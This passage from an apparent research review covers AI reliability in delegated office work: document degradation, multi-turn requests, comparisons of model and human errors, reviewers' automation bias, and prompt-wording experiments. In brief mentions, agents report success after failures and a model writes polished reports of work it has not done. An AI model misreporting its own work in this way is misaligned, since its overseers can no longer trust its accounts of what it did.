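The model started every edit with no memory of the earlier ones, so it cannot have improved with practice. One likely reason the losses slowed is that some documents are much more fragile than others. Suppose a third of the documents lose 17% of their remaining content on every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average would be 94.3% after one round trip and about 72% after ten, staying within about a point of GPT-5.4's actual scores throughout. Real documents don't divide this neatly, though. The average in this example could never fall below two thirds,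 but GPT-5.4 fell to 58.7% when Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits.

The main results might also understate the damage to a document that goes through 20 different edits at work. Most sets of documents had fewer than ten different round trips, so the later ones repeated earlier ones. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 kept about 87% of the content after repeating the same round trip ten times. With varied edits to the same documents, it kept about 67%, so new kinds of edit cause most of the loss.

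Most of the loss is sudden, which the averages don't show. Drops of ten points or more in a single round trip account for about 80% of the total degradation. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.4 points per run to these drops, but only 55% of its runs had one, so the affected runs must have lost about 48 points each on average. After 20 edits, a document is therefore often either in fairly good condition or badly damaged. Stronger models made about as many small errors as weaker ones, but their large failures came later and less often.

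A run of good edits is only modest evidence that the next one is safe. Of the GPT-5.4 runs that got through the first ten edits without a sudden drop, about 22% had one in the next ten. Someone who delegates a long editing job would do better to compare the document with an earlier version after every major edit than to inspect the first few edits closely and then stop.

### A stress test and its limits

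Microsoft's follow-up clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test of work with little human checking between steps. The benchmark does not measure user satisfaction or overall task success. *Further Notes* also says that the benchmark's simple harness does not represent products built for a particular kind of work. Such products can reduce the damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight.

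This is a reasonable limit on what the study shows, but the clarification gives no figures for how much those measures help. Microsoft also sells AI products for office work, so it has a commercial interest in the distinction. The clarification still describes reliable delegation of long tasks as an unsolved problem.

*DocOps* (July 2026) tested agents in several harnesses on 210 document-editing tasks. Their performance fell substantially when a task required them to keep track of more changes and preserve the document's structure. Longer tasks may also be harder in other ways, so this does not isolate the effect of length. In Toloka's policy tasks, failed runs were not longer than successful ones.

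Newer models still undo some of their own progress. *LEGO-Anything* (2026) had four OpenAI models build three-dimensional scenes by writing code, and scored the scenes at intermediate stages. GPT-6 Astra lost progress less often than the three GPT-5.6 models, but all four sometimes ended with a worse scene than one they had already made. Building scenes is quite different from office work, but the result is a good reason to save earlier versions of anything an agent works on for a long time.

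### Requests that arrive in several messages

In the editing study, errors carried through the document. They can also carry through a conversation, because the model's input for each new answer includes its earlier ones. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) by splitting complete requests into pieces. In one math problem, the first message asked only for the profit on a house, and separate later messages gave the purchase price, the repair costs and the rise in value.

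Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and summaries. They scored 39% lower on average when the request arrived in pieces over several messages than when it arrived complete. The scoring even favoured the split version, because the model could answer after every message and only its best answer counted. When the researchers put all the pieces into one message as a list, models kept about 95% of their original score. Splitting the request therefore lost little information, and the drop came from spreading it over several messages.

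The models tended to answer too early. They guessed the missing details, wrote a full solution and kept relying on it after the user supplied the real details. Outcomes also became much less predictable. On the same split request, a model's good runs (the 90th percentile) scored about 50 points higher than its bad runs (the 10th), more than twice the gap for complete requests. The good runs were only about 16% worse than those for complete requests, so the models could often still do the task.

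Warning the model in the system prompt that the request would probably be incomplete and arrive over several messages improved scores by only about 1%. Repeating all the earlier parts of the request in each new message helped more, but scores stayed below those for a complete request. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues recommend asking the model to collect all the requirements into one instruction and starting a new conversation with it. This also changes only the prompt, and it probably works better than the warning because it removes the failed attempts from the model's input.

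The models in the original study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now out of date. In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models and found that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen with real users. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions, as a person often would. It attributes the drop mainly to models misreading what users mean, and finds that rewriting the users' messages before the model answers recovers much of the loss. But the simulated users also never change their minds, so Laban suspects that real conversations could go worse.

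Later tests partly support this suspicion. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) found that frontier models sometimes treat withdrawn instructions as still in force. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), the user revised a price several times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro then reported an outdated one. Its earlier replies still contained the old prices, which competed with the new one. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 handled such changes more reliably.

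Training may remove much of the problem when the request is merely incomplete. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained five models, including small ones from Meta's Llama family, to wait for missing details and then answer as if they had received the complete request. This closed most of the gap. The study did not show that the same training works on a frontier model.

Scores also drop in tests with follow-up questions, but the cause is less clear. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the next, perhaps only because the follow-up questions were harder.

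In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8, one of the newer models, scored 74.7% on opening requests, about 65% on the first follow-up and 68.6% on the second, so its errors did not keep building up. Some of the drop after the opening request may come from the grading, because the judge did not have the results of earlier tool calls and could not always check where the model got its information.

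## How do the errors differ from those people make?

People also make mistakes in office, medical and legal work, so a model's error rate is hard to judge without the human rate for the same task. Few studies report both. In the ward-round records described earlier, GPT-5.1 made about two thirds more errors than the physicians. In other fields, experts did better than the model in some comparisons and worse in others.

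### Twenty scripts for 7,700 datasets

In a 2016 competition, teams of statisticians had to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets. The organisers took 58 background variables from a real study and simulated who received the treatment and their outcomes, so they knew the true effects. Each team wrote a single script to analyse all the datasets, working only from a description of the data. In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026), Perrett, Elliott and colleagues gave the same instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2, which newer models have since replaced. They ran it 20 times, starting afresh each time, and compared the results with the competition entries.

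The table sorts the 20 scripts by method. It gives errors in standard deviations of the outcome, and statisticians consider an effect of 0.8 on that scale large.

| Approach of the script | Scripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting method, mostly written from scratch | 9 | Notably worse than the human entries; typical errors in the five worst ranged from 3 standard deviations to 219 billion |
| Causal forests, using an existing software package | 8 | Similar to mid-ranked human entries |
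| Did not run | 3 | No estimates |

The human teams used a wide variety of methods, yet their error scores had a standard deviation of only 0.029. The standard deviation for the model's scripts was 709, even with the two worst scripts excluded. No script matched the best human entries, even though those entries were ten years old.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model. The statisticians presumably tested their scripts before entering them, while Perrett and colleagues ran whatever the model produced. A person who saw an estimate of a hundred billion standard deviations would know that something was wrong. Also, the human figure measures how much teams differed from one another, because no statistician wrote the script 20 times. The study is better evidence about running a model's scripts unchecked than about a statistician working with a model.

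The five worst scripts all used weighting methods, so an instruction to use an established package might have prevented their errors. Perrett and colleagues did not test this. They argue that improving the prompt would take statistical expertise, so a better result would partly reflect the prompt writer's skill. That is a fair point about credit, but a company that employs a statistician would still benefit from the better prompt.

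### Physics, diagnosis and research judgement

In theoretical physics, the best model has been right where experts made mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. The model's answers were correct in all of these cases.

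This does not give an error rate for physicists. Answers were rechecked when the model disagreed with them, so a mistake that the model shared would have gone unnoticed. The specialists also wrote problems in their own narrow fields, while the model attempted all 50.

In a medical trial published in 2024, a language model also outperformed physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes how 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases, either with their usual resources alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 74% for physicians without the model and 76% for those with it. The model, the now outdated GPT-4, scored 16 points higher on its own than the physicians without it. Written cases leave out part of the job, since a doctor normally has to get the relevant facts from the patient. But the physicians with the model worked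 from the same cases, and access to a model that did better alone barely helped them.

Models have done worse than researchers at judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's margin of error is about ten points either way, so even 60% may be no better than guessing.

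The test measures agreement, which favours people. Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held strongly after a discussion, and only pairs whose scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before the discussion, the researchers agreed 53% of the time, partly because some had misread a proposal. In the comments on *TASTE*, a reader objected that people had only about ten minutes per proposal, while the model wrote little reasoning and could not search the web.

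Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are among the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right, well below chance. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. Consistently applying a wrong criterion could produce such a low score, though 18 pairs are too few to be sure.

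Another study of research judgement had the opposite result. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026), two small models trained for the task together judged 63% of 89 management research pitches correctly. The majority view of 48 experts was correct on 42%. The models were wrong on 33 pitches and the experts on 52, with 20 pitches in common. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have had about 19 in common (33 × 52 / 89), so the models were only slightly more likely to be wrong on a pitch the experts had misjudged than on any other. Models from different companies share far more of their errors with each other than these models shared with the experts.

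### The case for a different kind of mistake

Schneier and Sanders (2025) make the best-known argument that the errors differ in kind, in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*. They think AI mistakes differ mainly in how strange they are, rather than in how frequent or severe. People tend to err at the edges of what they know, and more often when tired or distracted. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. Many safeguards rely on such patterns. Casinos rotate dealers because people make more mistakes after doing one task for too long, and hospital staff count surgical instruments in case they have left one inside a patient.

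Schneier and Sanders argue that language models make errors at seemingly random points across all subjects and express just as much confidence when they are wrong. A model might be as likely to claim that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus problem wrong. People therefore can't rely on a model just because it correctly explains what makes a product profitable, since it might still be wrong about what money is.

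They also point out similarities. Small changes in wording can alter a model's answer, as they can people's answers to opinion polls. Models favour familiar place names, much as people favour whatever comes to mind first. Hackaday's *AI Mistakes Are Different and That's a Problem* (2025) adds that people are often confidently wrong too, though it agrees that the kinds of mistake differ.

The essay dates from January 2025, and the strongest models now make far fewer absurd errors. Its claims about difficulty and confidence still matter because they affect which parts of a model's work a reviewer should check.

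### Hard for people, easy for the model

How hard people find a problem only partly predicts whether models will get it wrong, so a manager who checks only the parts of a job that people find hard could miss errors. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) compared models' accuracy with the error rates of hundreds of thousands of candidates on 339 maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. Human error rates explained 27% of the variation in models' accuracy from problem to problem when the models answered directly, and 18% (a correlation of about 0.4) when they reasoned first. The second figure may be low partly because the best models made so few errors that there was little variation to explain. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, got 99.4% right.

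Reasoning also introduced errors on problems that people find fairly easy. On 11 of 204 such problems, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-32B was right without reasoning and wrong with it. Models sometimes abandoned a textbook method for a more elaborate one. Models with nearly the same score can also fail on different problems. Turning on reasoning mainly helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the problems people find hardest, and Claude Sonnet 4 with easier ones.

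Other tests have found similarly weak links:

| Test | Models | Link with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles | Two open-weight models, one at three effort settings | Correlation of 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Deliberately obscured program code | Small reasoning models | Correlation of 0.30 to 0.47 |
| The same code | Models without reasoning training | Close to zero |
| Dutch word puzzles | GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments got wrong |

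The puzzle results come from *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026), the code results from *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026), and the word puzzle results from *The Shared Word* (2026). None of these tests covers ordinary office work, and only *The Shared Word* tests a recent frontier model.

Models tend to do worse on what people find hard, and in the workplace tests described earlier their mistakes clustered in decisions that require judgement, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that errors are random. But what people find hard is a weak guide to where a particular error will be. In the physics test, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 of the 50 research problems but failed one of the other four because it took its starting data from a published paper instead of from the question. Weaker models used formulas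 for five dimensions in a problem that had four. Chandra and colleagues say some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert.

### Similar wrong answers

Models and people often fail at different tasks, but their mistakes can look much alike. LeGris and colleagues used abstract puzzles that show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The odd shape is also the rightmost one in the first two examples, and many people coloured the rightmost shape red, although the third example contradicts this.

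To find the rule behind a wrong answer, LeGris and colleagues had a language model make small edits to a program for the correct rule. They kept any edited program that produced exactly the same wrong answer. These programs suggest that both people and models settle for rules that are too simple or fit only some of the examples. The most common error in both groups was relying on the wrong feature. Software that compared the programs could not reliably distinguish the more accurate models' errors from human ones. The less accurate models' errors were easier to recognise.

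The method probably exaggerates the similarity. It can find only errors that are a few edits away from the correct rule, and it reproduced only about half of the wrong answers. Stranger mistakes, like those Schneier and Sanders describe, would mostly be among the answers it did not reproduce.

Research on logic gives some evidence that stronger models err more like people. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that typical human fallacies made up a larger share of stronger models' errors, although the correlation across 38 models was only 0.36. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that frontier models' answers matched people's less closely than a smaller model's did on a test of everyday reasoning, in which GPT-5.2 was right 87% of the time and people 71%. These findings can both be true, because a model that is right where most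 people are wrong will match them less overall, even if its few remaining errors are typically human.

### Confidence and doubt

In the study by Perrett and colleagues, people and the model were both overconfident in their statistical estimates, and the model was more so. If someone gives a 95% interval for each of many estimates, about 95% of those intervals should contain the true value. Nearly all the model's scripts fell short of this. Many of the human entries did too, but they generally came closer to 95% and had shorter intervals.

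Modest language is not a reliable sign of good judgement. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (2026) compared models with doctors and psychologists who decide on disability benefits. The models averaged 41 points on a questionnaire about intellectual humility, and the experts averaged 29. Higher scores did not go with more consistent decisions in either group.

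People's confidence is therefore a poor standard for judging models. Biases also contribute to about three quarters of doctors' real-life diagnostic errors, according to *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*. But people who work together for years can learn what a colleague's hesitation means. It is harder to learn when to doubt a model. In Toloka's tests, reports of success sounded much the same after most failures as after real successes, and a developer may replace a model within months.

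### One mistake, a thousand offices

A person's mistake usually affects only that person's work, while a popular model can make the same mistake for all its users. Suppose 1,000 offices face the same tax question. If each has an accountant with an independent 5% chance of getting it wrong, about 50 offices will get it wrong. If they all use a model that always gets the same 5% of tax questions wrong, either none of them will or all 1,000 will. The average error rate is the same, but when the model is wrong, no office can discover the mistake by comparing its answer with another office's.

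Real accountants are not fully independent, because they attend the same courses and read the same guidance. Models, for their part, don't always repeat themselves. Of the 20 statistics scripts, 19 used one of two approaches, and none tried Bayesian additive regression trees, which has consistently been among the best methods for this kind of problem. But the coding mistakes differed so much that one user could have received a usable script and the next a useless one.

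### What happens after a correction

An employee can remember a correction the next day. A correction to a model has no effect on a new conversation unless software saves it and puts it back into the input, so mistakes found in the first statistics script could not help improve the 20th. The competition's organisers did use what they learned, combining features of the best entries into nine new ones, and some of those features have since become standard practice.

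The studies here do not measure how much this difference between people and models matters. A fair test would give both the same job for several weeks, correct them in the same way and count how often each error returned. Chandra and colleagues believe that feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents in the physics test, but they did not try it. A developer can train a new version on past mistakes, which may help every user at once, though the upgraded models in Toloka's tests also failed some tasks that had worked before.

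### Why reviewers miss the errors

People usually take shortcuts when they review a colleague's work. They check the difficult parts, worry less about someone with a good record, and take a polished report as a sign of care. These shortcuts work less well with a model, because it can fail at something easy and write a polished report about work it hasn't done.

A record of correct advice can lead even experienced professionals to accept wrong advice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from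 82% to 46%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in apparent AI advice, not the accuracy of any real product.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that researchers in Pakistan ran in 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could choose whether to consult GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into the model's advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% on average and the other group 84.9%, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the whole gap came from the three cases with bad advice, the first group scored about 23 points lower on those cases.

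*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Correct advice helped them a great deal, so it is hard to tell people simply to ignore the model. Physicians in the 2024 trial with GPT-4, by contrast, seem to have made too little use of good advice.

Reviewers also miss errors when checking is their only task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 44% of the wrong ratings and objected to 10% of the correct ones. They caught 55% of the ratings that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. If a model got 10 of every 100 ratings wrong, reviewers with the same record would catch four or five of them and object to nine correct ones.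 About 6.5% of the ratings they accepted would still be wrong, so review would cut the error rate by only about a third.

*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that omissions may again be especially hard to spot. Models also tend to leave out warnings, which makes this worse because the missing warning may be what would have prompted a closer look.

People and models may also focus on different parts of a document. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers of the same research papers flagged largely different paragraphs. Each group may have found real problems that the other missed, or one group may have raised many unimportant points.

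None of these experiments showed reviewers the same errors under a human colleague's name. Radiologists might also defer to a respected senior doctor who was wrong. The experiments therefore show that reviewers miss many AI errors, but not that they would have caught more if a person had made them.

Review can still work well in the right conditions. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking such a note can often compare it with what they remember saying, which is much easier than judging a diagnosis or a legal argument from the text alone.

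## Which changes of wording and instruction have been tested, and what did they change?

Human reviewers miss many of a model's errors, so preventing them with a better prompt would be useful. In tests so far, politeness, threats, offers of tips and expert roles have hardly affected average accuracy. Stating a missing rule or formula can help a great deal, and so can putting one agent in charge of the result. But many of the harder errors remain even when software repeatedly rewrites the prompt in response to them.

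### "Please" and "I order you"

The best-known tests come from the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania. *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on GPQA Diamond, which consists of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The researchers asked each question 100 times with each prompt. One prompt began "Please answer the following question" and another "I order you to answer the following question".

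Switching between "please" and the order changed GPT-4o's accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points. GPT-4o did better on some questions with "please" and on others with the order, and the differences cancelled out over the whole set. A 60-point change on one of the 198 questions moves the average by 0.3 points, so a few large gains make little difference to the average unless most questions move the same way.

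Chance does not explain swings that large. With 100 attempts per prompt, random variation would typically be about 7 points on a question that the model gets right half the time. Part of the reason may be that the researchers set the temperature to 0, so the software nearly always picked the most probable token. If two answers are almost tied, a slight change in wording can put the other one ahead, and the model will then give it on most attempts. A user can't tell which wording suits which question without already knowing the answer, and learns very little about the next question from finding that "please" fixed one error.

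The required answer format had a more consistent effect. Both models did best when the prompt asked for the answer in a fixed sentence, and accuracy fell when Meincke and colleagues removed this requirement. They caution that the effect of formatting can differ between models.

### Thinking step by step

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared the instruction "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly, without explanation. The Wharton group put the same questions to eight models, 25 times each.

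Average accuracy rose in the five models without built-in reasoning, by between 4.4% (GPT-4o mini, where the gain could be chance) and 13.5% (Gemini 2.0 Flash). But most of them did not become more dependable. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2%, because writing out its reasoning sometimes led it to a wrong answer on questions it otherwise always got right. A refund desk that needs the right answer every time would be worse off, even with a higher average.

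An ordinary user would also notice smaller gains, because these were measured against a prompt that forbids explanation. Without either instruction, many of the models worked through the problem anyway. Among the three models with built-in reasoning, o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3%, and all three took 20% to 80% longer. Many recent models reason before they answer, so telling them to do so probably adds little.

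### Threats, tips and expert roles

*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared a plain prompt with eight variations, on five models and two sets of questions. Six variations added a line to each question. Some lines promised the model a thousand or a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch it, report it to HR or kick a puppy, or said that the answer was very important to the user's career. The other two variations added longer stories.

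Of these 80 comparisons, 15 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about four at the usual threshold, so some of the effects are probably real, but most were small and some lowered scores. The largest effects came from the two stories. One was a mock email saying that the model would be shut down if it failed, and two Gemini models did worse because they responded to the email instead of the question. In the other, the model had to play an expert who needed money for a mother's cancer treatment. This raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on engineering questions by nearly 10 points, but no other model showed a comparable gain.

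Results on single questions again shifted, by up to 36 points in one direction and 35 in the other. These shifts are less convincing than those in the politeness test because each prompt had only 25 attempts. At that sample size, random variation is typically about 14 points, and one or two of the 198 questions could differ by 36 points even if the added line had no effect.

Telling a model that it was an expert did not consistently help either, even when the expertise matched the subject. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why You Shouldn’t Ask Chatbots to Act Like an Expert* summarises the fourth study in the series, which tested six models on almost 200 PhD-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty. Asking the models to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six. When the assigned expertise did not match the subject, some models declined to answer for lack of expertise, in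 some cases on more than 10 of 25 attempts.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often encourage users to assign the model a role, according to Knowledge at Wharton. This can still be good advice for tone and presentation, which the study did not grade. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, thinks roles mattered more when language models first came out.

The Wharton tests have two limits. The first three reports used models from spring 2025 or earlier, all of which newer models have replaced. The tests also used exam questions, which already state the goal and supply the facts, so better wording has little to add, whereas a two-line request to draft a contract leaves out far more.

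### Are newer models still sensitive to wording?

*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications* (Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on work tasks at the software company ServiceNow. The models summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents, and filled in forms, all based on 420 invented IT problems. The researchers then changed the prompts in ways that should not matter much, such as altering the punctuation or tone, moving the instructions, asking for another output format or translating the text. A model lost points when a change altered both the content and the quality of its answer, whether the new answer was better or worse.

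GPT-5.2, the steadiest model in the test, scored 90.7 out of 100 when the researchers changed details such as spelling and tone, and 91.2 when they moved parts of the prompt. But it scored only 93.3 when they sent the identical prompt twice. It would therefore have lost about 7 of the 9 points without any change to the prompt, because its answers vary from one run to the next.

Some smaller models were much more sensitive. Llama 3.1 8B scored 92.8 with identical prompts and 63.3 when the order changed, and Gemma 3 12B failed to produce valid XML. Size alone did not determine sensitivity, since Ministral 3 8B, which is as small as the Llama model, came close to GPT-5.2. The results suggest that a clumsy prompt does less harm with a good model than it once did, so rewording is also less likely to correct a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 judged most of the answers, so subtle errors may have gone unnoticed.

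Models appear more sensitive to wording under a stricter measure. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) describes a test that presents each task in several close variants and gives credit only if the model solves all of them. Even GPT-5, the most robust model tested, lost 18.3% of its usual score on this measure. Some of this loss would occur without any rewording, because passing several attempts in a row is harder than passing one.

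### Spelling out the calculation

A prompt can do more when it adds information. In *Evaluating Semantic and Syntactic Understanding in Large Language Models for Payroll Systems*, Maclean, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to compute net pay for 100 invented employees at each of five levels of difficulty. At the three easier levels, a one-sentence request produced 99% or 100% correct results. At the two harder levels, they compared this request with prompts that defined the main columns, explained the calculation in prose, or gave the formulas. The table shows the percentage of employees whose pay was correct to within five cents.

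| Payroll and system | One sentence | Column definitions | Prose explanation | Formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex: GPT-5 Auto | 85 | 66 | 66 | 100 |
| Complex: Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complex: Perplexity Pro | 85 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Complex: Grok Auto | 12 | 97 | 98 | 99 |
| Very complex: GPT-5 Auto | 0 | 0 | 8 | 29 |
| Very complex: Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Very complex: Perplexity Pro | 0 | 16 | 12 | 100 |
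| Very complex: Grok Auto | 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

On the complex payroll, adding a few definitions raised Grok's score from 12% to 97%. No threat or tip in the Wharton tests had nearly as large an effect. But the same definitions lowered GPT-5's score from 85% to 66%, and Claude did worse with every addition. GPT-5's drop looks worse than it was, because although it got more employees' pay wrong, its average error fell from $9.17 to $2.22.

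More detail sometimes changed nothing. Grok's average error on the very complex payroll was $28.93 whether it received the definitions, the prose or the formulas. Because the average over 100 employees matched to the cent, Grok almost certainly kept making the same mistakes, even after it received the exact calculation.

The formulas may have been part of the problem. The published example for the hardest payroll multiplies by an exchange rate, although Maclean and colleagues describe the starting amount as already converted. If the answer key also converts twice, a model that converted only once would have lost marks. The researchers also did not retry failed runs, so some differences between neighbouring columns could be due to chance. All four systems are now out of date.

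### Warning the model about a known error

When a model keeps making the same error in office work, the natural response is to warn it. Mostly Serious' *When AI Fixes the Summary but Leaves the System Wrong* reports a small test of such a warning. The consultancy placed GPT-5.4, which newer models have since replaced, in a simulated company with support tickets, billing records and work orders, where later messages corrected earlier ones. In 32 of 36 runs, at least one record was still wrong at the end. The model often used the new information in its summaries but not in the records behind them.

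The consultancy then compared runs with and without a general instruction to check and correct the affected fields whenever new information arrived. Tools, timing and scoring stayed the same. All nine runs failed without the instruction, and seven of nine failed with it.

This is weak evidence that the instruction helped at all. If it had no effect and two of the 18 runs happened to succeed, both would be runs with the instruction about 24% of the time. The instruction may have helped more than the count suggests, because a single wrong field failed a run even if the model had corrected several others. Mostly Serious sells help with designing AI workflows, so it benefits from the conclusion that prompts are not enough. But the small effect is consistent with the study of split requests described earlier, in which a warning in the system prompt improved scores by only about 1%.

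### What happens as instructions pile up

Every warning is one more instruction, and models follow a smaller share of their instructions as the number grows. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models with between 10 and 160 rules at once, such as words to include or avoid, an exact opening and a number of paragraphs. Software checked each rule. With 80 rules, no model, including Claude Sonnet 5, produced an answer that met them all. Presenting the rules as bullet points, plain lines, prose or a table made no difference, nor did putting them in the system prompt or the user's message. At 160 rules, position did affect compliance, but moving the rules helped two models, hurt two and had no effect on the fifth.

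A single broken rule fails the whole answer, as a single missed criterion did in the handbook test, so models can fail completely at 80 rules even if they follow most of them. Earlier tests that Kutomanov reviews counted instructions one by one. In one, 20 models had to include up to 500 given words in a business report. When given all 500, the best model included 68%, and most of the errors were omissions. The best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of instructions taken from real agent applications, which mix rules about format, tools and special conditions.

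Kutomanov also directly measured how many rules a model could follow at once, using meaningless text and rules that each replaced one word with another. GPT-4o mini, a small and outdated model, could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. The limit fell by about half when the text consisted entirely of words to replace. Office instructions are less uniform than these rules, so the figure doesn't show how many rules a model can follow in a real system prompt.

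Repeating requirements can recover some of the loss. In another test from Kutomanov's review, models answered questions in conversations of up to 20 turns, with new requirements for the form of the answers added along the way. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised the share that the models met by an average of 22 percentage points. Part of the difficulty was therefore finding the requirements among the rest of the input.

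Extra rules can also make a model less accurate. In one case, a requirement about the form of the answer cut a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A rule added to prevent one error may cause another, which is a good reason to rerun old test cases after each addition.

Changing the model can matter as much as changing the list. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) tested models on business questions answered from retrieved documents. The best model broke 660 instructions and the worst broke 1,330.

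### Letting software rewrite the prompt

People mostly improve prompts by trial and error, and software can run more trials. Fatahi Bayat, Aminnaseri and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling*, built a system in which one model improves another's prompt. The system runs the prompt on practice questions, has a model diagnose each wrong answer, and groups the diagnoses into recurring faults. The improving model then rewrites the prompt using those faults and the history of earlier revisions, and the cycle repeats. The researchers chose the best version on a second set of questions and tested it on a third.

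The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, with GPT-5 rewriting its prompts. The last column gives the gain as a share of the original shortfall from 100%.

| Task | Original prompt | Improved prompt | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several passages | 55.5% | 68.4% | 29% |
| Mathematics | 58.1% | 70.5% | 30% |
| Financial formulas | 72.3% | 84.0% | 42% |

These gains are substantial, and they held on questions the system had not used for its revisions. But they depended on which model did the rewriting, and with any of three others the score on financial formulas rose by less than two points. GPT-4.1 was also an old model by then and may have had more to gain than a current one.

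The useful additions were specific. For the questions on several passages, the original prompt told the model to reason from the context and verify its answer. The improved prompt told it to copy the shortest matching phrase, to give only the year if the question asked for a year, and to check which company had bought which. Some of these instructions fix the reasoning, but others only tell the model how the test is marked. An answer of "about 100" can be marked wrong when the expected answer is "100", even if the difference wouldn't matter to a user.

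Making the prompts longer did not reliably improve performance, which levelled off after the early revisions or fluctuated as the prompts kept growing.

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also tracked how many consecutive revisions each fault persisted through. In mathematics, the most persistent faults were arithmetic and algebra mistakes, misread questions and misused definitions. In finance, they included choosing the wrong formula and applying the wrong timing convention. The researchers conclude that the lasting failures are deeper reasoning errors, not formatting problems. This conclusion fits mathematics and finance better than the questions on several passages, where copying the wrong stretch of text and giving the answer in the wrong form were also among the most persistent faults.

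The experiment also tested whether a prompt can make a model report lower confidence. GPT-4.1 had to give its confidence in each answer as a number from 0 to 1. The researchers graded these numbers with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. For the questions on several passages, the score started at 0.438. A confidence of 1 on every answer would give a score equal to the error rate, here 0.445, so GPT-4.1 apparently reported near-certainty almost every time.

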